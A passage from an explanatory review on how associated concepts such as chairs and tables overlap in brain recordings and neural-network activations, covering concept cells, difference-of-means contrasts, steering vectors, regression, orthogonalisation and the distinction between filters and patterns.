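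The absence of an effect in visual cortex need not contradict Bonner and Epstein, because the two experiments tested different things. Bonner and Epstein asked whether each voxel's responses vary with the kind of place an object comes from, while Bracci and colleagues asked whether the whole pattern for an animal resembles the pattern for its habitat. A region could respond slightly more to animals from cold places than to animals from warm ones without its response to a polar bear resembling its response to ice. Comparing whole patterns can also miss a weak signal when a much larger difference dominates them, as the difference between animals and scenes does here.

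### Single neurons that respond to related concepts

The clearest evidence that the same brain activity can help represent several associated concepts comes from people with epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brain to find where seizures begin, and these electrodes can also record individual neurons. In the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and is essential for memory, some neurons respond to any photograph of a particular person or place, and even to the written name. Researchers call them concept cells.

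De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, studied such neurons when they respond to more than one picture. In recordings from 49 patients, they found 261 units that responded to several pictures. About half were single neurons, and the rest were small groups of neurons that the electrode could not separate. To estimate how closely two people or places were associated, they measured how often web pages mention them together. Pairs that activated the same unit were more closely associated than other pairs, even within a category such as actors. Twelve patients also rated the associations, and for single neurons the difference between these two sets of pairs was larger in the patients' ratings than in the web measure.

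The overlap was small, however. If a neuron responded to one picture, the chance that it also responded to a closely associated one was about 4%, compared with 1% for a weakly associated one. Most neurons that respond to a person do not respond to that person's closest associates. The experiment used mainly people and places, but if objects work the same way, a pattern across many neurons could distinguish a chair from a table quite well, even though a few neurons respond to both.

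According to *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, most neurons that responded to several stimuli fired in the same way to each. Someone reading only one such neuron could not tell which stimulus the patient had seen and which were only associated with it.

A patient might also see one actor and think of another, in which case the neuron would represent only the second actor. De Falco and colleagues argue against this based on timing. Their neurons responded after 253 milliseconds on average, compared with 409 milliseconds in an earlier experiment where people recalled a picture from a cue. This makes recall less likely as a general explanation, but the recall times varied so much (the standard deviation was 291 milliseconds) that recall can't be ruled out for an individual neuron.

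Researchers also dispute whether these neurons respond to associations at all. Some have proposed that they respond to visual features that different faces share. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reply that the experiment behind this proposal showed each picture only once and used a weak criterion for a response. They also describe a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in the *Rocky* films. The first two men hardly look alike, so this favours an association in the patient's memory, but it is a single example. Quian Quiroga also co-authored the 2016 experiment, so he is defending his own account.

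The task also affects how single neurons respond. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept cells while patients compared pictures. Thirty-three of the cells also responded, after a delay, to pictures of other things, but only when the patient had to compare those pictures with the cell's preferred concept. The same photograph of a table might therefore evoke the concept of a chair in one task but not in another.

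### What the conflicting brain results allow one to conclude

It seems well established, at least for parahippocampal cortex, that an object shown alone produces activity that varies with the objects it usually appears with. It is still unclear how much of this activity reflects those absent objects and how much reflects properties the objects share. In EEG recordings of people who were not attending to the objects' meaning, almost none of the activity could be attributed to context alone.

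Results from single neurons don't show whether associations will be detectable in larger patterns. De Falco and colleagues found that neighbouring neurons were no more likely than chance to respond to associated things. A voxel or a scalp electrode adds up the activity of many neighbouring neurons, so a sparse link between "chair" and "table" could exist in individual neurons but be undetectable in fMRI or EEG. A null result from either method is therefore weak evidence that the association is absent.

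I think lasting associations make up a small part of the response when people just look at an object, and a larger part when the task requires the association. No experiment covered here has tested this directly by showing the same isolated objects under both kinds of task while controlling for shared meaning. Until one does, researchers can't take a figure such as "10% of the chair pattern is table" from the literature, and have to measure it for their own objects, task and brain region.

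### The same test in artificial networks

Researchers can change what an artificial network learns from, so they can test directly whether co-occurrence in the training data causes the mixing. Bracci and colleagues first examined four networks trained to recognise objects. In the middle layers, animals and scenes were separate, as in visual cortex, but in the last layers the pattern for each animal was close to the pattern for its habitat.

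They then trained one type of network repeatedly, varying how reliably each kind of object in the training images appeared on its own kind of background. The correlation between the networks' patterns and the co-occurrence prediction was 0.01 with no such regularity, 0.20 at 58% regularity, and 0.32 at 100%. The networks also recognised objects most accurately at 100% regularity, which is a reason to expect any network trained on ordinary photographs to learn the background along with the object.

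Similar activation patterns alone are weaker evidence of association, because associated objects can also look alike. In *Contextual associations represented both in neural networks and human behavior*, Aminoff, Baror and colleagues (2022) showed image networks pictures of objects from 73 contexts, each on a white background. At every layer, related objects such as a bicycle and a helmet produced more similar activations than unrelated ones such as a bicycle and a fork. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, so some of the similarity there probably comes from how the objects look. The similarity matched people's judgements of which objects belong together only in the later layers.

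VLMs allow a more direct test because a researcher can ask them what type of scene an object comes from. Vilas and colleagues tested two models, LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL3.5, in this way on 2,392 object-scene pairs. The models chose among eight types of scene, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Image and scoring | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Full scene, exact answer | 96.2% | 97.0% |
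| Object alone, exact answer | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| Object alone, any scene type where that object occurs | 85.5% | 84.7% |
| Object alone, indoor or outdoor | 93.8% | 85.0% |

The relaxed score, in the third row, is fairer because a chair on a grey background could come from a bedroom as easily as from a living room. However, a random guess is also more likely to count as correct, and would do so half the time for an object that occurs in four of the eight scene types. The exact score is therefore safer evidence that an object shown alone carries information about its scene, while the relaxed score mainly shows that many of the errors were reasonable.

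The models did better with objects that occur mostly in one type of scene. An increase of one standard deviation in this specificity, P(scene|object), roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. The models also did better with objects that appear often in that type of scene and with objects that were larger in the picture. A bathtub should therefore evoke its room more reliably than a chair does, so a chair direction should be easier to separate from any particular room than a bathtub direction.

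LLaVA still chose the right scene in 41.8% of the cases where it misidentified the object, and InternVL in 31.0%. The wrong names on offer came from other types of scene, so a model that inferred the scene only from the name it chose should usually have chosen the wrong scene. The models therefore seem to use some information about the scene that doesn't come from the object's name.

However, an object's name alone is enough to produce the association. When Vilas and colleagues gave InternVL's underlying language model only the name, without the image, it reached 94% on the relaxed score, higher than the full model with the image. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the image activations contained the scene. The model could have inferred the scene only when the prompt asked for it, as the people in the scanner may have done when their task was to judge co-occurrence.

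To look for the scene in the image activations, the researchers took the activations for small patches of the lone object and measured how strongly each layer favoured the word for the correct scene. Even in the first layer, this measure predicted which trials the model would get right, with an AUROC of 0.67 for LLaVA and 0.63 for InternVL. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct trial scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 would be guessing.) The AUROC peaked at about 0.8 in the middle to late layers. For "indoor" and "outdoor", the measure was uninformative in LLaVA until the last few layers, even though the model answered correctly 93.8% of the time, so the information behind those answers must have been elsewhere or in another form.

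They also compared the activations with and without the background for patches that lay entirely on the object, so the pixels inside those patches were the same both times. The cosine similarity averaged 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL, where 1 would mean that removing the background did not change the activation's direction. Part of the change may be a reaction to the large area of plain grey, which is unusual in a photograph. Even so, the activations at a chair's location depend heavily on what surrounds it, so keeping only the chair's patches from a dining-room photograph does not remove the dining room's influence.

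## Building contrasting stimuli and subtracting their activations

Since the dining room affects even the patches that show only the chair, researchers usually compare two sets of inputs, one with chairs and one without. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other to get a contrast activation. This cancels out anything that affects both sets equally but keeps any difference between them, even if it has nothing to do with chairs.

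### The procedure

1. Choose the positives, for example 200 photographs with a chair.
2. Choose comparison photographs without a chair.
3. Record the activations for all of them at the same layer and position in a network, or in the same voxels of a brain.
4. Average each set, unit by unit.
5. Subtract the comparison average from the positive average.

*Selective Steering* (2026) gives the usual formula, known as the difference of means. With $n_+$ positives $x_i^+$ and $n_-$ comparison inputs $x_i^-$, it is

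$$d = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \mu_+ = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h(x_i^+), \qquad \mu_- = \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_-} h(x_i^-).$$

Dividing $d$ by its own length gives a direction of length 1, which researchers often use as the concept direction.

Any two photographs differ in hundreds of accidental ways, such as the colour of the wall. Averaging over larger sets reduces the effect of these differences, but not of differences that recur. If most of the chairs stand next to tables, the table's contribution will remain after subtraction, and another thousand similar photographs will only make the estimate of that contribution more precise.

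Of all directions of length 1, the normalised difference of means has the widest gap between the average scores of the two sets. The mixed chair-and-table direction also looked good on its training data because of a wide gap, so a wide gap alone doesn't show that a direction isolates a single concept.

An average also hides differences among the chairs. Office chairs and armchairs may produce quite different patterns, and the mean then lies between them. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) study a filter called a conceptor, which can keep many directions at once. In their tests on positive and negative reviews, the single line through the two means kept about a quarter of the squared length of new activations, while a conceptor with 20 directions kept about half. They caution that the extra directions may partly reflect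 topic or wording, so a filter that keeps more of the pattern may not capture more of the concept.

### The chair and the table in numbers

A simpler version of the earlier example shows what remains after the subtraction. Suppose the researcher could read each pattern on three axes for chair, table and room. A chair alone on a plain background gives (1, 0.4, 0.3), because it also evokes some table and room activity. A table alone gives (0.4, 1, 0.3). When a photograph shows both, the two patterns add up to (1.4, 1.4, 0.6).

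Now suppose that tables appear in 80% of the chair photographs and in 20% of the others, and that nothing else affects the pattern. The averages and their difference are:

| | Chair axis | Table axis | Room axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with a chair | 1.32 | 1.20 | 0.54 |
| Average without a chair | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Contrast activation | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

With this contrast as the concept direction, a lone chair scores 1.24 × 1 + 1.00 × 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.3 = 1.78. A lone table scores 1.64, or 92% as much. With even a little noise, these scores would often fail to distinguish a chair from a table.

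The researcher can fix part of this by making tables appear in the same share of both sets. Any share works, including zero, because the tables cancel in the subtraction. The contrast is then (1, 0.4, 0.3), which gives the lone chair a score of 1.25 and the lone table 0.89, or 71% as much.

Matching improves the contrast but does not remove all the table activity. Of the 1.00 on the table axis in the unmatched contrast, 0.6 came from tables in the photographs, which matching removes. The other 0.4 came from table activity that the chairs evoked, and removing it requires a separate correction for correlated concepts.

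### Chairs, houses and faces

Neuroscientists were subtracting brain responses to chairs and other categories long before anyone tried this on a language model. *Distributed Representation of Objects in the Human Ventral Visual Pathway* (Ishai, Ungerleider and colleagues, 1999) used fMRI to compare people's responses to chairs, houses and faces. For each category, it found a region of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, that responded more to that category than to the other two. These regions were in much the same place in different people.

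The regions that responded most strongly to chairs, houses and faces each also responded significantly to the other two categories. Ishai and colleagues concluded that the representation of a chair extends well beyond the region that responds most strongly to chairs.

A subtraction can hide how strongly a voxel responds to each category. If a voxel responds at 5 to chairs and 4 to houses, the contrast is 1, and a reader who sees only the contrast might think houses barely affect it. A voxel that responds at 5 to both has a contrast of 0, even though chairs activate it strongly. Researchers should therefore report the average response to each category as well as the difference.

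Houses and faces are also a narrow comparison, like the walruses in Cash's kangaroo example. A region that responded to any small manufactured object would have passed the test, so researchers would need to compare chairs with at least tables and stools before calling a region a chair region.

### Choosing the comparison images

Each kind of comparison removes different things from the contrast.

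| Comparison | What cancels | What stays in besides the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | Whatever photographs have in common | Tables, dining rooms, furniture in general, evoked activity |
| Other furniture | Indoor settings, furniture in general | The other furniture, with a minus sign |
| The same scene without the chair | The room and everything else in it | The presence of some object in that spot, evoked activity |
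| A scrambled chair | Colour, brightness and some texture | The presence of any recognisable object, evoked activity |

Random photographs are easy to collect, and with enough of them the contrast at least doesn't depend on one odd choice. The example with 80% and 20% uses random photographs. Some will contain an unlabelled chair. If a tenth do, the subtraction removes a tenth of the chair's activation along with the background.

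Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, may have run into this with text. They looked for neurons that distinguish sentences about one concept from sentences about many others. They scored each neuron separately instead of subtracting averages, but they also had to choose comparison sentences. When they doubled the comparison set from 1,000 to 2,000 sentences, repeated searches agreed less on which neurons were most selective. One explanation they offer is that a larger set is more likely to include related material, since a sentence about cats may also mention dogs. The other is that more sentences activate more neurons with several meanings.

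Using other furniture as the contrast separates chairs from tables. In the example, a lone chair minus a lone table is (0.6, −0.6, 0). The room component cancels, and a lone chair scores 0.36 while a lone table scores −0.36. But a photograph with both scores 0, the same as a photograph with neither. The direction measures whether the picture has more chair than table, so it is useless for finding out whether a dining room with a table also has a chair. Comparing chairs with twenty kinds of furniture would make the negative weight on each kind smaller, but sofas and stools would still lower the score.

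Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues draw a similar distinction for opinions. "This film is wonderful" can be compared with "This film is awful" (a *bipolar* contrast) or with "This film lasts two hours" (a *unipolar* one). They built both kinds of contrast for sentiment, politics and expressions of depression, and moved activations the same distance along the direction from each. On a separate measure of which side a text was on, the bipolar direction moved the score by 0.29 standard deviations and the unipolar direction by 0.06. The measure favoured the bipolar direction because it also distinguished the two opposing sides, but the size of the gap shows how much the comparison set matters. Presumably much of the unipolar direction reflected whether a text expressed an opinion at all.

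A chair has no opposite, so its contrast has to be unipolar. Using tables as a substitute opposite would cause the problem with the dining room.

Scrambling the chair photograph, for example by cutting it into squares and shuffling them, helps rule out that a response is only to simple visual properties, such as brown wood or a certain brightness. But nearly any intact object would differ from its scrambled version in the same way, so this comparison alone can't isolate the chair.

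### Removing only the chair

The same scene without the chair is usually the best starting point because it comes closest to a matched contrast, in which the two sets differ only in the object. In a studio, one can photograph the scene with the chair and then without it. A computer can render thousands of such pairs.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) made such pairs with a driving simulator. Each pair showed the same road with and without a pedestrian, or with and without a traffic barrel. There were 500 images of each kind at each of six distances, from 5 to 50 metres, across ten simulated maps and several kinds of weather. The paper then trained probes on the activations of six small VLMs and tested them on a map not used in training.

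The probes were no better than guessing in the earliest layers. They were close to perfect by the middle to late layers of the part of the model that processes the image, though accuracy fell quickly as the object got farther away. The two images in each pair had the same road, buildings and weather, so the probes could not have relied on barrels appearing in certain places.

A probe that separates a barrel from an empty road may be detecting only that something is in the road, and so may respond just as strongly to a bin. Subtracting the activations for a dining room without a chair from those for the same room with one has a similar problem. The difference includes the response to the chair, but also whatever the network does when any bulky object occupies that part of the floor. Putting a plant of about the same size in the chair's place in the second image would cancel this general response,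 but would also subtract the response to the plant itself.

Real photographs must be edited to produce matching versions without the object. *What Do They See?* (2026) describes a collection of road scenes in which an image generator removes one object at a time and fills in the gap realistically, so a scene with 12 detected objects yields 12 edited versions. Earlier work blacked out the object instead. A black patch is an unusual input for a network, so the contrast also includes the network's response to the patch. Realistic editing avoids this, although *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) warns that the generator may also change content outside the marked area.

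Pairing does not change the arithmetic. For $n$ pairs, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues point out, the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right) = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

Shuffling the pairs would therefore give the same vector. It helps that both sets contain the same rooms, which also makes the estimate much less noisy. If a unit's activity has variance $\sigma^2$ across images, and its activity on the two images in a pair correlates at $r$, the variance of that unit's contrast over $n$ pairs is $2\sigma^2(1-r)/n$. With $r = 0.9$, a hundred pairs give as precise an estimate as a thousand unrelated photographs of each kind.

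### Crossing chairs with scenes

Matched pairs from dining rooms alone may give a direction that works only in dining rooms. A crossed design uses every combination of the object and the setting in equal numbers. For a chair, that could mean dining rooms and streets, each with and without one. Suppose the average activity of a unit is as follows:

| | Dining room | Street |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 6 | 3 |
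| No chair | 4 | 1 |

The chair adds 2 in the dining room (6 − 4) and 2 on the street (3 − 1), so its average effect is 2. The dining room adds 3 more than the street does, with or without a chair. In an ordinary collection where 80% of the chair photographs and 20% of the others come from dining rooms, the plain contrast would be 5.4 − 1.6 = 3.8, and nearly half of that would come from the room.

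The crossed design also shows whether the chair has the same effect everywhere, which the three-axis example simply assumed. The *interaction* is the effect in one setting minus the effect in the other:

$$(h_{\text{chair, dining}} - h_{\text{none, dining}}) - (h_{\text{chair, street}} - h_{\text{none, street}}).$$

Here the interaction is 2 − 2 = 0. It could well be negative, because an empty dining room may evoke a chair. Suppose a chair unit's activation is 1 whenever a chair is visible, but an empty dining room already raises it to 0.4. Subtracting the empty room then leaves 0.6, while subtracting the empty street leaves the full 1. The dining room comparison, supposedly the cleanest, therefore removes part of the chair's activation, and testing only dining rooms would not reveal this.

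A positive interaction is harder to interpret. The dining room may help the network recognise the chair, or the chair and the room together may evoke a table more strongly than either does alone.

A dining chair in the middle of the road is odd, and the network may respond to the oddness, so café terraces would be a better source of chairs on streets. Crossing only works for a few associated features at a time, because each added feature doubles the number of combinations. Adding tables brings the total to eight, and ten associated features together with the chair would need 2,048. In practice researchers cross the two or three that matter most.

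### A thousand contrasts in a language model

Text makes matching easier in one respect, because a language model can write both halves of a pair. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., October 2026) used such pairs to build contrast activations for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety, such as honesty, compassion and admitting an error. Each concept has a named opposite, so every contrast is bipolar.

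For each pair, the researchers wrote a sentence or two describing the distinction, with help from language models. A model then invented a situation and wrote two stories based on it, for example one in which someone admits an error and one in which the same person hides it. The researchers did this for every combination of five languages, ten genres such as diary and news report, and two story-writing models. With ten situations per combination, each side of a pair had 1,000 stories. The full set contained just over two million stories and cost about $500.

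They ran the stories through six models with eight or nine billion parameters each. They averaged each story's activations over all tokens after the first 50, then averaged the results across stories and subtracted.

Scherbakov and colleagues named an opposite because a label like "calm" does not determine a direction. Earlier work by Sofroniew and colleagues had compared each emotion with the average of all the others. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that most of those others are negative, so the vector for calm mostly follows a general line from bad to good. The vector would also change whenever someone added emotions to the list. A named opposite avoids this weakness, which random photographs share. But like any bipolar contrast, it may give a story with equal amounts of calm and anxiety the same score as a story with neither.

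#### How well the vectors held up

The result on the number of examples is perhaps the most useful for anyone planning a contrast. The researchers built vectors from small samples, tested how well those vectors separated new stories, and checked whether two independent samples gave the same direction.

| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
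| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

Vectors built from eight stories classified well but pointed in substantially different directions, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a direction is the right one. With 500 stories per side, two independent vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99.

The vectors also worked on stories from a language, genre or story-writing model that the researchers had left out when building them, with median AUROCs of 0.993 or more. Their direction changed most when the story-writing model changed. Vectors from the two models' stories had a cosine of only about 0.87, compared with about 0.95 for a change of language. The subtraction must therefore also capture some of the way a particular model writes about the concept.

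To test the vectors on real text, the researchers searched samples of 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 pieces of web text. They took the 128 highest-ranked candidates for each side of each concept and had another language model check whether the marked passages expressed it. All 1,036 concepts had at least one confirmed example in every model family, and about 1,025 had at least 16. The vectors can therefore find their concepts outside the synthetic stories. The test is weaker evidence about false alarms, because a concept with 16 correct passages among its top candidates could also have many wrong ones.

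#### Neighbouring concepts and telltale words

The vectors for related concepts were very similar. In one model, the vector for warmth had a cosine of 0.943 with the vector for empathy and 0.850 with the vector for care. Its median cosine with all the others was 0.163. For comparison, the lone chair and lone table in the numerical example have a cosine of 0.71. A text that moved the activations only along the empathy direction would get 94% of the warmth score of a text that moved them equally far along the warmth direction.

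The researchers showed that such neighbours are distinct vectors rather than noisy copies of one, since even the closest pairs were more than twice as far apart as sampling error would explain. They can still be hard to tell apart in a single text, and Scherbakov and colleagues acknowledge that a high score may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

Much of the vectors' closeness comes from a few components that many of them share. The largest accounts for 23% to 25% of their combined squared length, and the researchers interpret it as running from bad to good. This component is somewhat like "furniture" in a chair contrast. Whether to remove it depends on which features count as constitutive of a concept. Goodness is probably part of the concept of compassion, but it is less clearly part of the concept of writing code that passes its tests.

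The stories also differed in ways that matching the situation did not remove. Among the English stories about errors, "sorry" appeared in 39 of the 200 where someone admitted one and in none of the 200 where someone hid it. The word is associated with admitting an error, as a table is associated with a chair. For the median concept, word counts alone separated the two sides with an AUROC of 0.986, so a vector could in principle separate them very well by tracking vocabulary.

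To test how much the vectors depended on particular words, the researchers replaced the 60 most telltale words for each of ten concepts with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place". Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.94 or more with the originals. The vector for pushing utilitarian arguments fell to 0.78, so it had depended heavily on the replaced words. Ten concepts are a small sample, and removing individual words leaves associations that a writer expresses in other ways, but for most of these concepts the contrast seems to capture more than a list of typical words.

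### Contrast activations as steering vectors

Adding a contrast activation to a network's activations turns it into a steering vector. The usual rule is

$$h' = h + \beta d,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength and a negative value pushes away from the concept. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares the main recipes. Activation Addition subtracts the activations for a single pair of prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs, so it uses the difference of means. Representation Engineering takes the differences between pairs and finds their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. A single pair is quickest, but it keeps every accidental difference between the two prompts.

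Scherbakov and colleagues also tested their vectors this way. They gave the models neutral prompts, added a vector while the model wrote, and had another model grade from 0 to 2 how well the answers expressed the concept, stayed relevant and read fluently. At the best settings, the combined score averaged between 1.18 and 1.27, so steering generally worked without ruining the text.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had less success with plain addition. Their judge found that the steered answer expressed the target quality more strongly than the unsteered answer in only 13.4% of comparisons, counting ties as failures. The rate was 50.1% for one-direction conceptor filters and 74.4% for asking for the quality in the prompt. The two experiments used different steering strengths and grading methods, so their results do not contradict each other, but a good contrast activation does not guarantee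 strong steering.

In the numerical example, steering with the unmatched contrast to raise the chair axis by 1 also raises the table axis by 0.81 and the room axis by 0.39. Matching tables reduces these side effects to 0.4 and 0.3. The extra table may be welcome when someone wants the model to describe a furnished dining room, but if they want a chair on a beach, even the matched vector pushes the description partly toward an indoor scene.

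## Separating concepts that usually occur together

Researchers often cannot get matched pairs of images, for example when they work with an existing photo collection or with scans from a finished experiment. If chairs and tables usually appear together in that data, their estimated directions overlap, which interpretability researchers call entanglement.

### Neckties and moustaches

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as beards, neckties and blond hair. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for each attribute from the activations of image networks. Beards and neckties look nothing alike, but their directions were similar because in CelebA both occur mostly in pictures of men. Attributes that rarely occur together, such as moustaches and makeup, tended to have opposing directions.

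The researchers then added the necktie direction to the internal code of an image generator. The new pictures had neckties, but some of the faces also gained a moustache or eyeglasses.

Overlap can come from the collection or from the network, and the two kinds need different remedies. The necktie direction probably overlaps with "beard" because of who wears neckties in these photographs, and a different collection would reduce that. But the network may also use some of the same units for both concepts. In the numerical example, a lone chair gives (1, 0.4, 0.3) and a lone table gives (0.4, 1, 0.3). These patterns have a cosine of 0.71 even though neither photograph contains the other object.

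### Estimating the chair and the table together

Regression on several concepts at once can keep the tables in the photographs out of the estimate for "chair". The researcher labels each photograph for both objects and fits

$$h(x) = a_0 + a_{\text{chair}}\,c(x) + a_{\text{table}}\,t(x) + e(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is 1 if photograph $x$ contains a chair and 0 otherwise, $t(x)$ does the same for tables, and $e(x)$ is what remains. The vector $a_{\text{chair}}$ is the activity that a chair adds when the presence of a table stays the same.

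In the unmatched collection, 80% of the photographs with a chair and 20% of the others had a table. If half of all the photographs have a chair, there are four kinds:

| Photograph | Share of the collection | Average pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Chair and table | 40% | (1.4, 1.4, 0.6) |
| Chair only | 10% | (1, 0.4, 0.3) |
| Table only | 10% | (0.4, 1, 0.3) |
| Neither | 40% | (0, 0, 0) |

Adding a chair changes the average by (1, 0.4, 0.3), with or without a table. The regression gives exactly this change, while the plain contrast gave (1.24, 1.00, 0.48). The regression therefore achieves the same thing as matching photographs, but by calculation.

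This correction depends on the 20% of photographs that show one object without the other, and on the chair adding the same activity with or without the other object. It also accounts only for what someone has labelled. If the chairs usually stand on rugs and nobody labelled the rugs, rug activity stays in the chair estimate.

### Removing the table direction

Regression leaves the overlap that comes from the network. With (1, 0.4, 0.3) as the concept direction, a lone table still scores 0.89, against 1.25 for a lone chair. Orthogonalisation removes the part of the chair direction that lies along the table pattern:

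$$w = a_{\text{chair}} - \frac{a_{\text{chair}} \cdot a_{\text{table}}}{a_{\text{table}} \cdot a_{\text{table}}}\; a_{\text{table}}.$$

The fraction is 0.89 / 1.25 = 0.712. Subtracting 0.712 times the table pattern leaves about (0.72, −0.31, 0.09).

| Photograph | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Lone chair | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| Lone table | 0.89 | 0 |
| Chair and table | 2.14 | 0.62 |

A chair now gets the same score whether or not there is a table beside it, which subtracting lone tables from lone chairs could not achieve. The room still affects the score slightly, because raising only the room axis by 1 adds 0.09. A careful researcher would therefore remove the room direction as well.

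Erogullari and colleagues orthogonalised all their directions at once, by adding a penalty to the objective that they used to find them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2.$$

The first term rewards directions that fit the labels. The rows of $C$ are the concept directions, scaled to length 1, so $CC^\top$ contains their pairwise cosine similarities. The penalty is zero when all the directions are at right angles to each other, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's weight.

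After 300 rounds of training, the directions were at or near right angles, and the average AUROC had fallen only slightly. A small $\alpha$ raised it a little, while a very large $\alpha$ made it collapse. The results varied by attribute. In one network, AUROC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". In the example pictures, the new necktie direction added a necktie and left the rest of the face largely unchanged.

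A direction that partly follows beards can still have a high AUROC for neckties. Erogullari and colleagues also ran a more demanding test that measured the damage from removing a concept. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn to use timestamps as a sign of blond hair. They put a white box in half of the pictures with a timestamp and in 10% of those without one.

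They then subtracted the timestamp direction from the network's activations. With the ordinary direction, the network did slightly better on pictures that all had timestamps, but much worse on clean ones. With the orthogonalised direction it did well on both.

Still, making two estimated directions perpendicular does not guarantee that each concept stops affecting the other's score. In the numerical example, the perpendicular pair closest to the chair and table patterns is about (0.98, −0.02, 0.21) and (−0.02, 0.98, 0.21). A lone table scores 0.43 on the new chair direction, which is 42% of a lone chair's score. Changing the researcher's "table" direction does not change the activity that tables produce, which is still (0.4, 1, 0.3). The chair direction must be perpendicular to that activity for tables not to affect the chair score.

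### Filters and patterns

The direction (0.72, −0.31, 0.09) is good for detecting chairs but is a poor description of the activity they produce. Its second number is negative, which could be misread as a chair lowering activity on the table axis, but a chair raises it by 0.4.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this by distinguishing a filter, which detects the concept, from a pattern, which is what the concept adds to the activity. These are the reading and writing directions that Doumanoglou and colleagues distinguish. For the chair, the filter is (0.72, −0.31, 0.09) and the pattern is (1, 0.4, 0.3).

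Haufe and colleagues' simplest example has two sensors. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal, so the filter is (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0) because the brain signal reaches only the first sensor. Someone who read the filter as a map of the brain would also look for the signal at the second sensor, where it is absent. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue.

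The weights can be even more misleading. In another of their examples, only one sensor's average differs between two conditions, and its readings correlate with the condition at 0.83. The best classifier gives the other sensor twice as much weight because that sensor helps to cancel noise, and the classifier's output correlates with the condition at 0.92. In the chair filter, the negative weight on the table likewise cancels activity that tables would otherwise add to the score.

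#### Turning a filter into a pattern

For filters in the columns of a matrix $W$, Haufe and colleagues give the corresponding patterns as

$$A = \Sigma_h\, W\, \Sigma_s^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ holds the covariances between units and $\Sigma_s$ the covariances between the scores that the filters produce. With one filter, this amounts to measuring how strongly each unit's activity varies with the score.

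In a collection where chairs and tables are unrelated, the formula turns the chair filter back into (1, 0.4, 0.3), apart from a scale factor. But in the unmatched collection it gives (1.24, 1.00, 0.48), the same as the plain contrast, because photographs with a high chair score usually contain a table. The table axis therefore varies with the score, even though the score doesn't depend on tables. Converting the chair and table filters together recovers both patterns, because the formula is then a regression on both scores.

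Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, use a standard formula that goes the other way, from a difference of means to the direction that best separates two groups:

$$w \propto (\Sigma_A + \Sigma_B)^{-1}(\mu_A - \mu_B).$$

Here $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the covariances within the groups. The filter equals the plain difference if activity varies equally in every direction, which is unlikely when chairs, tables and rooms occur together.

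#### Concept vectors built from patterns

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applied the distinction between filters and patterns to image networks. A concept vector is usually the weights of a probe, which makes it a filter. The paper proposed using the pattern instead, and showed that for labels with two values, the pattern is the difference between the two classes' mean activations.

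Pahde and colleagues found the true direction of a concept, such as a timestamp, by comparing activations for the same image with and without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on three datasets, the patterns aligned better with the true direction, while the filters separated the images better. They therefore recommend filters for tasks that depend on detecting whether a concept is present.

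They also used both kinds of vector to stop networks from relying on timestamps in photographs of skin lesions. For one network, accuracy on images that all had timestamps rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern, and to at most 60% with a filter. However, its accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76% with the pattern, but stayed at 82% or more with the filters.

A pattern is unaffected by distractors unrelated to the concept, such as the heartbeat, but it still picks up anything that tends to occur with the concept. The entangled beard and necktie directions in CelebA were patterns of this kind. The table therefore still needs to be included in the regression, even when using a pattern instead of a filter.

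### Dividing a layer's variation among concepts

Researchers sometimes need to know how much of a layer's activity depends on a concept, for instance when checking a medical network for shortcuts. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this that builds on variance partitioning and adds a rule for the share that several concepts could explain equally well.

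1. List the labelled concepts, add the outcome that the network predicts, and put all concepts and units on the same scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of units that vary together most strongly. The technique is partial least squares.
3. Subtract what this pair explains and look for the next, stopping when a new pair explains less than 1% of the covariance.
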